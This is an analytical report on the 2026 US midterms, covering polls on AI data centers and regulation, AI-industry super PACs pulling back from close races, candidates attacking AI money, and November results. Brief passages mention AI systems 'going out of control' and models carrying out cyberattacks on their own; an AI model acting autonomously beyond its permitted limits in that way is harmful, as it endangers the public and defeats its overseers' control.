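Many Americans disliked what the AI industry was doing in 2026, but it is harder to show that this is why the networks left close races. Voters objected to data centers, feared for jobs and wanted stricter rules, though someone could hold one of these views without the others. Of the three, only opposition to data centers is known to have grown while the networks were spending.

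### Data centers, jobs and regulation

Seven in ten Americans oppose having an AI data center in their area, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026). From March 2 to 18, Gallup asked whether people would favor or oppose "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence". The sample was 1,000 adults, according to Engadget's *Americans really don't want AI data centers close to their homes*. Forty-eight percent were strongly opposed and 7 percent strongly in favor. In the same survey, 53 percent opposed a local nuclear power plant, and opposition to nuclear plants has never passed 63 percent since Gallup first asked in 2001.

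Most opponents of data centers gave reasons that had little to do with AI itself. When Gallup asked a web panel in April to explain their views, half the opponents mentioned the resources a data center uses, mainly water and energy. About a fifth worried about traffic, crowding and other effects on local life, and a similar share worried about costs such as higher utility bills.

A later survey, Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), covers 1,320 adult citizens interviewed between June 16 and July 19. Sixty-one percent opposed new data centers in their area, up from 49 percent in February and March. Gallup's figure for the same period in the spring was 71 percent, probably because the answer choices differed. Annenberg let people say they neither supported nor opposed the construction, and a quarter did so in the summer.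 Among people who took a side, 70 percent were opposed in the spring, close to Gallup's result, and 81 percent in the summer.

General opinions of AI did not move in the same way. In the summer, 39 percent of Annenberg's respondents expected AI to affect the country badly over the next ten years, compared with 42 percent in the spring, a difference within the margin of error. Another 18 percent expected it to do good. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI was also unchanged, at 68 percent.

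| Opinion | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Survey in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly oppose a local AI data center | 56% | 48% | 39% | Gallup, March |
| Oppose new local data centers | 69% | 53% | 54% | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June and July |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 61% | 58% | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June and July |

Opposition to data centers was also largely separate from dislike of AI. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 54 percent expected it to harm the country, compared with 29 percent of the heaviest users. Yet 60 percent of the heaviest users opposed a local data center, almost as many as the 64 percent of nonusers.

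Annenberg's respondents were more likely to expect AI to hurt jobs than to help them, by a margin of 46 points. Jobs were also the main argument for data centers. Among people who favored having one nearby, 55 percent told Gallup that it would bring work. A candidate who defended a data center as a source of jobs could therefore be addressing voters who feared that AI would take theirs.

Leading the Future's favorite argument, made in its ads and its nonprofit's messages, was that AI is a way to beat China. But Annenberg found that people who expected AI to hurt the US in that competition outnumbered those who expected it to help by 38 percentage points. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* reports that more general praise of AI was also unpopular. Only 38 percent of voters agreed with the most popular positive statement it tested, a claim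 about faster scientific progress by OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman.

Polls in competitive states also showed strong support for safeguards. Stanciuc's *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* (2026) describes a poll in which more than 70 percent of voters in Iowa and Ohio favored AI safety measures. In February, AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) had reported demand for guardrails in a survey of 3,969 likely voters in eight states.

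Public demand for regulation was a problem for Leading the Future and should have helped Public First. Anger about data centers threatened candidates who wanted them built, but neither network had made data centers its main subject before Building the Future appeared in October.

It is also unclear how many people would vote on these issues. In late August, Impact Research surveyed 2,400 likely voters in Alaska, Iowa, Ohio and Texas for Navigator Research's *Expanding the Battleground* (2026). When asked to choose five priorities for Congress, 48 percent included the cost of living and 47 percent included government corruption. Jobs, health care and government spending came next, and AI was not among the top issues Navigator listed. Data centers could still influence votes through those concerns. In Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), Democratic consultant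 Larry Huynh said that the election was about "costs and corruption", and that data center builders had received tax breaks while voters paid higher electric bills.

### The poll on candidates with AI money

In a poll by the progressive firm Data for Progress, about three-quarters of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio said they would be less likely to back a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC supported that candidate. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) reported the results on October 8. According to its headline, voters saw AI money as more toxic than money from AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby.

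Guardrails Alliance, the pro-regulation super PAC, commissioned the poll. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* reports that the group draws on rank-and-file employees of the large AI companies. The group was running ads against candidates whom Leading the Future had supported, and it stood to gain if candidates read the results and refused help from the industry. A campaign group chooses which questions to pay for and which results to release, though its interest in the outcome doesn't make the answers false.

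The larger problem is that "less likely" records the direction of a reaction but not its size. A Republican who is certain to vote for the Republican candidate can still answer "less likely", and so can a Democrat who would never have voted for that candidate. Neither answer changes the result. Respondents are also told who backs the candidate, which most voters never learn, and asked to react to that fact alone. In a real election, the candidate also has a party, an opponent and positions on other issues.

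Another advocacy poll shows how easily such questions produce large numbers. Environmental Voter Project's *Midterm Battleground State Poll* (2026) surveyed 5,014 likely voters in eight states, including the same three. Nineteen percent said they would rule out candidates who supported moving away from fossil fuels. Of the rest, seven in ten said they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who made that a top priority, or about 57 percent of everyone surveyed. But only 23 percent of Democrats and 19 percent of independents put climate change and pollution among their top three issues. Few strategists would conclude from this poll that most voters in Iowa or Texas would choose a candidate based on fossil fuels.

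Responses also depend on how the question is worded. In a poll of the California district of Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, Tech Oversight (2026) found that 56 percent opposed his efforts to weaken state laws on catastrophic AI risk. Only 43 percent said they would be less likely to back a candidate who supported weakening those laws. This question was about a policy and the Guardrails question was about money, so the gap between 43 and 75 percent may mean that voters dislike the industry's money more than its positions.

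A better test would describe the same candidate to two random groups of voters, mention AI backing to only one group, and compare how many in each would vote for the candidate. Asking people to choose between two candidates also helps, because it forces a trade-off. In a May poll summarized by Political Bytes' *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big* (2026), voters were more likely to choose a candidate backed by supporters of strict AI rules than one backed by supporters of looser rules.

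A small effect on votes could decide a close race. If an election is tied and one voter in 50 switches to the opponent because of a candidate's AI money, the candidate loses by four points. A candidate leading 65 to 35 would still win 63 to 37 after the same switch. A group that feared its support might hurt candidates could therefore keep helping those in safe seats, and Leading the Future spent most of its fall money on such seats.

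### The case that hostility caused the retreat

Neither network has said that public hostility made it avoid close races. Rivals inferred that motive from the spending, as did the campaign finance and industry observers Sledge cites. The most direct of these observers was Rick Claypool, a research director at the watchdog group Public Citizen, who said the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout" and AI systems that nobody had asked for.

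Others came to the same view before The Intercept published its figures. On October 2, Dayen (2026) argued in *AI Has Become a Punching Bag* that the industry's richest figures were holding back because their money might hurt candidates more than it helped. Two weeks later, Hashim and Irwin blamed several mistakes, chiefly a bad bet on public opinion. They wrote that incidents of AI systems going out of control over the previous few months had caused a backlash that made Leading the Future's positions untenable.

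The timing partly supports this explanation. Opposition to data centers rose between the spring and July, the networks' spending peaked with the New York primary in June, and little money followed in the fall. On The Intercept's podcast, Sledge said the AI super PACs had "followed that evolution of the public's opinion" throughout their existence. Annenberg finished its interviews in mid-July, so it may have missed much of the reaction to the summer's incidents.

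But the public was already hostile when the networks were spending freely. Seven in ten people opposed local data centers in March, and support for more regulation among Annenberg's respondents was as strong in the spring as in the summer. On June 22, the day before the New York primary, Michigan Public reported growing public discomfort with AI's effects on jobs, energy bills and society. The two networks had still spent more on that race than on any other. If hostility caused the retreat, something must have persuaded the networks that it mattered more than before.

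The Bores race may have done that, because it made the donors themselves a subject of the campaign. Sledge suggests it forced the industry "to step away from the limelight". A strategist who had ignored polls about AI in March could hardly have missed how quickly money and attention came to Bores's defense. This account fits the order of events, although no internal document or named strategist from either network confirms it.

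Some of Leading the Future's candidate choices also fit a response to public hostility. It spent $200,000 supporting Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, which Hashim and Irwin describe as far from the group's original mission. The group may have wanted an ally who was safe from attack over AI, or it may only have wanted access to an incumbent. The main evidence against this explanation is its support for Darline Graham. It backed her in a tied Senate race through an affiliate created to promote data centers, which a group worried about public anger over them would not normally do.

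Unpopular groups do not have to leave elections, either. Maia Hibbett, Sledge's colleague at The Intercept, found that AIPAC was still spending heavily in many races and that its candidates usually won. The AI industry was also still willing to spend on politics in general. Dayen cites a Public Citizen tally of $227 million that executives who attended a White House lunch on September 29, their families and their companies gave to President Trump's campaign, super PAC and favored projects, or paid in legal settlements. Much of that money dates from before the fall, so it doesn't show that donors moved their money from Congress to the president. It does suggest that the industry's most prominent figures were willing to pay for influence when voters were not being asked to judge a candidate by that spending.

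### What Altman and Brockman said

Sam Altman made the industry's best-known admission in early October, when he said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Brendan Bordelon interviewed him for Politico, and ИноСМИ published a Russian translation of the article, *Полное отсутствие понимания* (2026). Altman understood why people viewed AI so negatively and did not think political money would change their minds. He argued that the industry should solve the problems that worried people, and that many of its members showed no understanding of the situation.

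Altman does not run Leading the Future and is not among its disclosed donors, so his remark does not explain the group's decisions. He was also talking about improving public opinion of AI, which the networks' candidate ads seldom tried to do. Altman had a reason to criticize the spending, because OpenAI was trying to distance itself from the group. Hashim and Irwin report that OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had helped found Leading the Future.

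In the same interview, Altman called for a system to hold companies accountable when their models carry out cyberattacks on their own. He also said he would welcome something stronger than the voluntary safety agreement that Trump and technology executives had just signed. *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he still differed with Anthropic on regulation and argued that AI's benefits justify accepting some harm.

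Greg Brockman's decision not to give a second $25 million is stronger evidence, because it involved real money. In February, according to Stan, Leading the Future was still telling The New York Times that the gift would arrive in the first quarter. In May, Brockman said in an interview that he did not agree with all of the group's spending decisions, and he sent his message to OpenAI staff in June. The public learned of it only on September 30.

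Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, links Brockman's decision to "intense backlash", and Guardrails Alliance claimed that pressure from inside and outside OpenAI caused it. Brockman's message mentioned only the distraction for people at the company. He had most reason to fear the anger of OpenAI's employees, who could embarrass the company or leave it. His withdrawal therefore shows that hostility to the super PAC had consequences, but it is little evidence of what voters in close districts thought.

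### Other explanations

At least five other explanations could account for some of the retreat. Each leads to a different expectation about the fall.

| Explanation | What it would lead one to expect |
|---|---|
| Primaries decide most seats | Little fall spending, by a plan made before the backlash |
| A Democratic wave made Republicans poor bets | Less money for Republicans in close races and more for Democrats |
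| Record ad spending reduced the effect of each dollar | Other single-issue groups also leaving close races |
| Donors withdrew | Too little cash for a fall campaign |
| The networks were saving money | Large sums left over and a plan for using them |

The importance of primaries explains why a group like Leading the Future would spend more in the spring than in the fall. It does not explain why both networks cut back after talking of expanding, or why Leading the Future did nothing more for Laurie Buckhout after the primary, even though her North Carolina district was competitive.

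Signs of a Democratic wave were plain by September. In *PAC Spending Reveals*, Dayen (2026) examined 49 House seats where the main Republican committee and super PACs were spending. Kamala Harris had won only six of them in 2024, and Trump had won 21 by nine points or more. Navigator found that disapproval of Trump's performance exceeded approval by 14 points across four states he had won by an average of 13.

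The only candidate Leading the Future supported in a contested race was a Republican. The Democratic wave may explain why it did little for other Republicans, since an industry group that wants allies in both parties might reasonably avoid candidates who were likely to lose, and might also fear angering the party that was about to gain seats. But the wave doesn't explain why the group didn't support Democrats in close races instead, even though its Democratic affiliate had cash. Democrats in those races may not have wanted its help while their party was campaigning against data centers, in which case the wave and the hostility to AI were partly the same explanation.

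Advertising was expensive. Spending on ads in House and Senate races passed $4 billion, according to The Intercept's podcast notes, and the two AI networks' fall spending was about 0.2 percent of that. Even Leading the Future's entire $34 million reserve would have been less than 1 percent. Democratic-aligned campaigns and groups spent $140 million on ads against data centers alone, by Newsweek's count, so Leading the Future could not have matched its opponents everywhere. It could still have made a difference in a few House races. Competition for airtime did not drive Fairshake out of the Ohio Senate race, and it makes spending in safe seats even harder to explain.

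The loss of donors hurt Leading the Future's prospects more than its immediate budget, since the group still had money left after the election. It may also have made the group's leaders more careful, because without new donations they would have to make the remaining money last.

Leading the Future may have been saving its money. Hashim suspected in October that the group would regroup with its remaining donors around a new and probably more partisan plan for 2028. The unspent $20 million is consistent with this, but also with the group having simply decided that its ads did no good. No one can tell which explanation is right until the group publishes a plan or spends the money.

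Public First's retreat is the hardest to explain by public hostility to AI alone. Most voters agreed with the group about regulation, yet it cut its direct spending more sharply than Leading the Future did. Some voters may have distrusted any group linked to an AI company, but other supporters of regulation were increasing their efforts. In mid-October, for example, Guardrails Alliance reported $1.65 million in new donations.

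Public First was more active in the fall than its direct spending suggests. In October it gave another $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, a longtime advocate of AI safety laws who was running for Nancy Pelosi's House seat in San Francisco. The Intercept's count of $1.1 million in general election spending by the network excludes this gift because it covers only ads and other direct expenditures. However, the gift supported a proven ally in a seat that Democrats were sure to hold.

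## How candidates campaigned against AI money and data centers

In South Carolina's Senate race, the Democrat, Annie Andrews, campaigned against Senator Darline Graham by calling her "Data Center Darline". The polls on AI money, by contrast, mostly asked voters about hypothetical candidates.

### "Data Center Darline"

Andrews's first general election ad came out the day after Graham won the Republican runoff with 52.3 percent of the vote, according to the Washington Examiner's *South Carolina Democrat launches first ad after Graham Nordone’s runoff victory*. By late September the campaign also had a website, *Data Center Darline* (2026), that set out the attack in full.

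The site opens with two quotes from Graham, "We have to have data centers" and "I just said I'm for data centers." The campaign then says that Graham backed nearly $70 billion in tax breaks for data centers, and that this would raise families' electricity and water bills. Under the words "Follow the money", it offers as his motive the more than $1.1 million that a pro-AI super PAC had spent to help him, with money from OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz. The site also lists local projects, including a $2.8 billion computing center in a former Kohler factory in Spartanburg, which residents are fighting in court.

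This argument starts from the cost of living, so a voter with no opinion about AI could still follow it. Candidates cited the donors to explain why a senator would let bills rise.

Graham did defend data centers, and the super PAC's spending is in FEC records. The tax claim is weaker. The campaign said that supporting data center tax breaks was one of Graham's first acts as a senator, but it did not name the bill. For the tax breaks, it linked to an article about the One Big Beautiful Bill, which became law in July 2025, a year before Graham joined the Senate. The campaign also did not show that the money had influenced Graham. Leading the Future looks for candidates who already agree with it, so Graham's views may have attracted the money.

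An outside group, Government That Works PAC, used the nickname in a television ad. Rouhandeh reported that the narrator asked whether Graham was ready to join the state's respected public servants, and said that "now data centers are bankrolling her campaign, so they get no regulations". That description was loose, because the money came from AI executives and investors and did not go to Graham's campaign, and Leading the Future says it wants national rules. Rouhandeh calls Government That Works a "dark money" group, so viewers could not easily look up who had paid for the ad.

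The attack began before most of the AI money arrived. Building the Future started running ads for Graham at least two weeks after the website appeared. Graham badly needed the help, but it fit the nickname because the group was created to back supporters of data centers.

Andrews campaigned on data centers along with other issues, saying in a statement to Rouhandeh that voters wanted a senator who would lower their costs, end the war, "stand up to data centers and special interests" and fix health care. Complaints about special interests were common among Democrats that fall. Government ethics came up in 30 percent of pro-Democratic ad airings in Senate general election races between September 7 and October 11, and in 6 percent of pro-Republican ones, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Discussion of Government Ethics Peaks in 2026, Driven by Pro-Democratic Advertising* (2026). In the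 same weeks of 2024, the figure was about 2 percent for each party. These numbers cover ethics of every kind, so they do not show how often the ads mentioned AI donors, but they suggest that AI donors gave Democrats a new example for an argument they were already making.

Candidates in other states used parts of the same argument. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown ran an ad saying that one of the world's largest data centers was going up in Wood County because Senator Jon Husted "gave away $2.5 billion to these out of state corporations and billionaires" (quoted in Newsweek). Husted had welcomed data centers as lieutenant governor. In Nebraska, an ad attacked Senator Pete Ricketts for supporting tax breaks for Meta. Public First had supported Ricketts in the primary, which shows how separate the campaigns for AI safeguards and against data centers were.

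### The campaign against Laurie Buckhout

Guardrails Alliance, the pro-regulation super PAC, chose its targets because Leading the Future had backed them. On October 7 it named three candidates: Republicans Aaron Flint in Montana and Jay Feely in Arizona, and Representative Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat. It planned to spend $1.2 million on digital ads, YouTube and streaming television, Curi reported.

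Laurie Buckhout, the Republican nominee in North Carolina's 1st District, was not on that list. The list showed the group's first general election purchases, so it must have added Buckhout's race during the last four weeks of the campaign. By White's count, the group spent $612,000 on the race, about $100,000 more than Leading the Future had spent helping Buckhout win the primary. At least one ad in the district attacked Buckhout over support from an AI super PAC, according to Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026), a study of campaign ads.

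Buckhout was in a worse position than Graham, having to answer for Leading the Future's help without getting any more of it. The attack may not have moved many votes. The sum was modest for a competitive House race, and voters also had the usual reasons to choose between a Republican and a Democratic incumbent.

According to Raw Story's *Democrats target four Republicans over 'nitroglycerin' issue that 'voters hate'* (2026), Tomorrow Together ran a $4 million campaign against four vulnerable House Republicans for siding with the AI industry, without waiting for an industry group to endorse anyone. Its founders were betting that voters were angrier about AI than either party realized.

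### Refusing support

A candidate who dislikes a super PAC's help has no check to send back, and can only tell voters that the help is unwelcome.

Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district includes the heart of Silicon Valley, turned down support from Leading the Future in the spring to avoid looking captured by the industry. His staff had not heard of the group's endorsement when a reporter called to ask about it in early April, according to The Information.

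San José Spotlight reported that child safety and technology watchdog groups had also called on Liccardo and other lawmakers to reject the endorsement. Tech Oversight Project's *COALITION LETTER* (2026), which 13 other organizations joined, made the same request of Representatives Clarke, Gottheimer, Gomez and Subramanyam. The letter stressed Leading the Future's connections to the Trump administration, which were likely to worry Democrats whatever they thought of AI.

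Representative Val Hoyle of Oregon distanced herself from Leading the Future, then changed course. She first responded to the group's endorsement by saying that "AI must be regulated so that it does not harm labor or people", and a spokesperson added that she had not sought it. Soon after a reporter asked Leading the Future for comment, Hoyle's office sent a new statement, which it then revised several times. In the last version, Hoyle said the group was "working to build a broader coalition around AI regulation" (Transformer, *An Oregon congresswoman distanced herself from Leading the Future — then backtracked*).

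Hoyle's spokesperson also said that, as far as the office knew, the group had spent nothing on the race. But its affiliate Think Big had reported spending $292,419 on ads for Hoyle, and the endorsement came after Hoyle filled in a questionnaire for Build American AI, the network's nonprofit. Transformer says the office may not have known that Think Big was part of the network.

In Illinois, Paul Kendrick, a candidate for the state House, told the Chicago Tribune that he did not welcome support from Meta's committee Making Our Tomorrow. In New York, Jack Schlossberg advertised that he had taken no money from AI super PACs. Ron Conway, one of Think Big's donors, had also donated to Schlossberg's campaign. This doesn't contradict the advertisement, because a personal donation is not super PAC money, but a voter might not see much difference.

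Activists tried to turn these individual refusals into a rule. QuitGPT, which had earlier run a boycott of ChatGPT, organized *Bleeding the Future*, a pledge to reject Leading the Future (LTF). More than 50 grassroots organizations supported the pledge, and the organizers wrote that there was "no higher priority than making LTF toxic". Signers included Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Greg Casar and Pat Ryan, all Democrats. Johnson (2026) reported in *Reject AI Billionaire Cash, Progressive Caucus Leader Casar Tells Democrats* that Casar, who leads the Congressional Progressive Caucus, was urging the whole party to reject AI billionaires' money by October 1.

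Markey, who has written bills to regulate AI, gave up little by signing the pledge, because Leading the Future was never likely to help him. Liccardo gave up more. Candidates could also use the pledge to attack opponents. Angela Gonzales-Torres, a democratic socialist running against Gomez in Los Angeles, signed it and said that any official who took the group's money had "sided with those profiting off our pain and problems".

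The pledge names only Leading the Future, but candidates also criticized their opponents' support from Public First, which favors AI regulation. Valerie Foushee's opponent did so in the North Carolina primary, as did Saikat Chakrabarti in San Francisco, where he ran against Scott Wiener, who wrote a California AI transparency law. Public First's popular position on regulation did not protect its candidates, because the attack was about AI companies' influence and worked equally well against a company that called for regulation.

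### The Tech Oversight Project's count

Just before the election, the Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against large technology companies, published the broadest count of these ads. The group found "tech accountability" messages in 136 races for Congress and governor, including 86 percent of the Senate races that the Cook Political Report rated toss-ups. Democratic campaigns used them more than four times as often as Republican campaigns.

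Staff searched the closed captions of television and radio broadcasts for certain terms near a political "paid for by" notice, reviewed each match and kept one copy of each distinct ad. They also looked through Meta's and Google's public ad libraries. The search covered July 1 to October 30 and used the terms "data center", "big tech", "tech giant", "surveillance", "online safety", "kids online", "children online" and similar phrases.

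The last column of the table can be calculated from the other figures, because a race in which both parties used the theme counts once in each party's column but only once in the number of races.

| Office | Races with such ads | Democratic campaigns | Republican campaigns | Both parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 100 | 91 | 18 | 9 |
| Senate | 17 | 16 | 2 | 1 |
| Governor | 19 | 18 | 8 | 7 |
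| Total | 136 | 125 | 28 | 17 |

The study counted a race if it had even one ad on the theme, so it measures how widely the theme spread, not how much campaigns relied on it. A candidate who mentioned data centers in a single radio spot counts the same as Andrews. The percentages for close races are also based on small numbers. The 86 percent figure is probably six races out of seven.

*The AI Election* does not list "AI" or "artificial intelligence" among its search terms, so the search could have missed an ad demanding safety tests for AI models. It would still have counted an ad about a data center's water use. The term "surveillance" could also have matched ads about police cameras or spying that have little to do with AI, although staff may have removed some of these when they reviewed the matches. The results are much more informative about data centers and the power of technology companies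 than about AI regulation, which they barely cover.

Tech Oversight Project acknowledges that its broadcast service misses some stations and all streaming television, and argues that an undercount only strengthens its findings. That is true of the total, but not necessarily of the gap between the parties. Google's ad library can't be searched by keyword, so staff had to know which advertisers to look up. Besides candidates, they prioritized groups such as End Citizens United and the League of Conservation Voters, which mostly support Democrats, so they were more likely to miss ads from Republican groups. This can't explain all of a four-to-one gap, but the true ratio may be lower.

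The comparison with earlier years is even weaker. According to the study, Democrats and their allies ran only two ads mentioning "Big Tech" from 2020 to 2024. The 2026 count uses a much longer list of terms, so the two figures are not comparable. The number of ads very probably rose a lot, because people had rarely argued about data centers before, but the study's data cannot show by how much.

The study attributes its $60 million figure, about $440,000 per race, to "some estimates". Newsweek's figure for Democratic ads against data centers is $140 million, more than twice as much for a narrower subject. The gap may exist because the $60 million leaves out many outside groups, or because the $140 million includes the full cost of ads that mentioned data centers only in passing. The larger figure is about 3.5 percent of the $4 billion spent on House and Senate ads.

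The sponsor had a stake in the result. Besides the April letter, its executive director endorsed the pledge against Leading the Future, and the study urges Democrats to "step on the gas" and not to squander "our victory". The study also argues that such wide use proves the message works, because campaigns test messages before paying to broadcast them. Wide use is reasonable evidence that many strategists expected the message to help. But campaigns also copy each other, and national party committees give the same advice to many candidates at once, so the 125 campaigns did not all reach that conclusion independently.

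The theme appeared in 74 percent of the races on the House Democrats' list of seats to take from Republicans, but in only about half of the races where they were defending a vulnerable member. This fits the idea that the theme was mainly an attack on incumbents.

### Candidates who claimed to favor AI safety

In the general election, candidates tried to present themselves as "the more pro-AI safety, pro-AI regulation candidate", Sledge said on The Intercept's podcast. The clearest examples concern data centers. Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, had spent years seeking data center investment. He imposed broad new limits in August after his Republican challenger, Stacy Garrity, complained of "rolling out the red carpet" for developers, according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026).

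Husted belatedly moved in the same direction in Ohio by sponsoring the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would have kept households and small businesses from paying for the grid upgrades that data centers need. The bill failed, and by Rouhandeh's count, groups skeptical of AI still spent more against Husted than against anyone else.

Some candidates talked about the dangers of AI itself. Pat Ryan, defending a House seat in New York, warned of AI models that "commit felony-level cyberattacks". Tom Perriello, a Democrat running in Virginia's 5th District, said that the people who built AI were begging lawmakers to take "existential and other risks seriously". Both were explaining why they had signed the pledge, so their remarks don't show whether they also paid for ads about these dangers. Tech Oversight Project found some ads that warned of AI's dangers or linked AI to denials of health coverage,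 but did not publish a separate count of them.

These claims rarely addressed whether Congress should override state AI laws, the question that divided the two networks. Hoyle had called an earlier attempt to do so "outrageous", and after the endorsement asked for "a broad federal framework based on common sense", a phrase either network could have accepted.

### Voters in both parties, ads mostly from one

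Majorities of both Republican and Democratic voters opposed local data centers and wanted more regulation of AI, but most of the ads came from Democrats. Part of the reason is that politicians were more divided than voters on data centers. Newsweek scored every member of Congress from 1 (skeptical of AI) to 5 (supportive) in five areas. The party averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, but on data centers Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

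President Trump made it hard for Republicans in Congress to turn against data centers. In August, he wrote that communities should refuse them only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor". Republican strategists were counting on Trump's supporters to turn out, and an ad against data centers would have contradicted him. The industry's money may also have played a part. Rouhandeh puts pro-AI groups' spending at $18.5 million for Republicans and $11 million for Democrats. That count is incomplete, but it suggests Democrats had more opponents backed by AI money to attack.

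Republicans who depended less on Washington campaigned freely on the issue. In Wisconsin, Tom Tiffany, a close Trump ally running for governor, attacked "data center David Crowley" in August, a month before the Andrews campaign's website appeared. Crowley, the Democrat, ran an ad about Big Tech with the line "make them pay". Chuck Gray won the Republican primary for Wyoming's open House seat after promising to "stop data centers" and calling for a federal ban.

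The Tech Oversight Project's figures show the same pattern. Democrats used the theme eight times as often as Republicans in Senate races and five times as often in House races, but only a little more than twice as often in races for governor. State and local officials decide much about data centers, including permits and many tax breaks, so a candidate for governor could oppose a data center without opposing Trump's national policy.

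Representative Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, had made Andrews's argument about electric bills months earlier. In May, she called for a one-year halt to new data centers in the state, declaring that "South Carolina is not Big Tech's personal power grid" (Office of Rep. Nancy Mace, *Rep. Nancy Mace Calls For One-Year Moratorium On New Data Centers*, 2026). *Nancy Mace pushes for statewide data center moratorium* (Long and Miller, 2026) described her as the latest of several Republicans to support such a freeze at home. Graham could therefore have taken a different position as a South Carolina Republican.

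In July, Public First Action announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among conservatives, according to *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). It was probably harder to persuade Republican politicians that they could safely agree with their own voters.

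## What the November results show

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, and most of the Republicans whom the AI super PAC networks had helped in close races lost. Republicans supported by Public First did about as badly as those supported by Leading the Future, although the two networks disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, so party explains the results better than AI policy does.

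### The contested races

Sataua and White between them describe seven close general elections in which one of the networks had spent money, in the primary or in the fall. In Florida's 25th District, each network had helped a different candidate.

| Race | Network | Candidate it favored | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future | Darline Graham, Republican | Lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
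| Montana, 1st District | Leading the Future | Aaron Flint, Republican | Lost, 45.7% to 51.5% |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future | Laurie Buckhout, Republican | Lost, about 46.8% to 50.1% |
| Florida, 25th District | Leading the Future | Jared Moskowitz, Democrat | Won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Florida, 25th District | Public First | Scott Singer, Republican | Lost, 46.4% to 51.5% |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First | Rhett Marques, Republican | Lost |
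| Nebraska, Senate | Public First | Pete Ricketts, Republican | Won, 50.3% to 43.7% |
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First | Manny Rutinel, Democrat, by opposing Gabe Evans | Won |

The percentages come from the count on the morning after the election. The Associated Press had not yet called the Montana race, but Flint had conceded to the Democrat, Sam Forstag.

Leading the Future's candidates won one of four races, and Public First's won two of four. The difference between the parties was much larger. Both Democrats won, and five of the six Republicans lost. Marques lost even though Alabama had redrawn the district to favor Republicans.

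Whether Leading the Future won any competitive races depends on which races count as competitive. Sataua counts the group's one success, Moskowitz's race, among the most competitive, but White, who follows the Cook Political Report's ratings, leaves it off her list. By White's standard, Leading the Future won none of its three competitive races.

Public First's best result was in Colorado, where it spent $599,445 against Evans in the fall and he lost. It is hard to say how much the ads contributed, because Evans was a Republican defending a competitive seat in a very good year for Democrats, and another super PAC had also helped Rutinel in the primary.

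The smaller AI groups' results also follow party lines. Alliance for a Better Future, the conservative group, supported four Republicans for the Senate, all of whom lost: Mike Rogers in Michigan, Susan Collins in Maine, Ashley Hinson in Iowa and Roger Marshall in Kansas. Among the pro-regulation groups, Guardrails Alliance opposed Buckhout and Flint, and Tomorrow Together opposed Marshall and Jon Husted of Ohio. All four of those Republicans lost too.

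Rouhandeh reports that groups skeptical of AI spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats. Almost any group with those targets would have had a good record in 2026.

In White's overall tally, the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the next morning. The PACs spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. Most of that was crypto money, especially in Ohio, so the dollar figures are weak evidence of how the AI groups did. White also counts Kansas as a defeat because $81,000 was spent supporting Marshall, although Tomorrow Together spent money to defeat him.

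### What a win rate measures

Buckhout's race shows why a super PAC's record is hard to score. Leading the Future paid for ads in the primary, which Buckhout won, and stayed out of the general election, which Buckhout lost. Citation Needed's *Elections* judges whether the industry achieved its goal in a race, typically by checking whether a supported candidate won or an opposed one lost. By that rule, Buckhout's race would count as a success in the primary but not in the general election.

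Groups can also raise their win rates by entering more easy races. That is how the crypto network Fairshake could claim to have won 92 percent of its races, although it won only 10 of the 18 competitive ones that White counted.

Fairshake did much worse in competitive general elections than in competitive primaries, winning only one of four. If White used the same list for both counts, Fairshake won nine of the 14 competitive primaries. The three general election defeats cost $58.6 million, while the victory, in Nebraska, cost almost $13.5 million. The 92 percent figure therefore obscures the network's losses in most of its biggest races.

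Leading the Future could report a similar win rate. Citation Needed counts $37.3 million in spending by the network across 50 races. Four of its candidates clearly lost: Graham, Flint, Buckhout and Jesse Jackson Jr., who ran in a Democratic primary in Illinois. If the network got the result it wanted in every other race, it won 46 of 50, also 92 percent. The real rate may be lower, since other candidates it backed may have lost too.

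The four defeats account for about $7.7 million, or 21 percent of the spending. Most of that is the $5.2 million that Citation Needed now lists for Graham, which is more than the counts published around the election. Another 22 percent went toward opposing Alex Bores, who lost. Leading the Future can therefore say that it was usually on the winning side, measured by either money or number of races.

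That is weak evidence of its influence, because so many of its candidates ran in safe seats. Transformer reports that Think Big, the network's affiliate for Democrats, spent $985,529 supporting Joe Morelle of New York and $599,280 supporting Jimmy Panetta of California, both House Democrats in strongly Democratic districts. It spent less, $309,574, supporting Moskowitz, who won by about five points.

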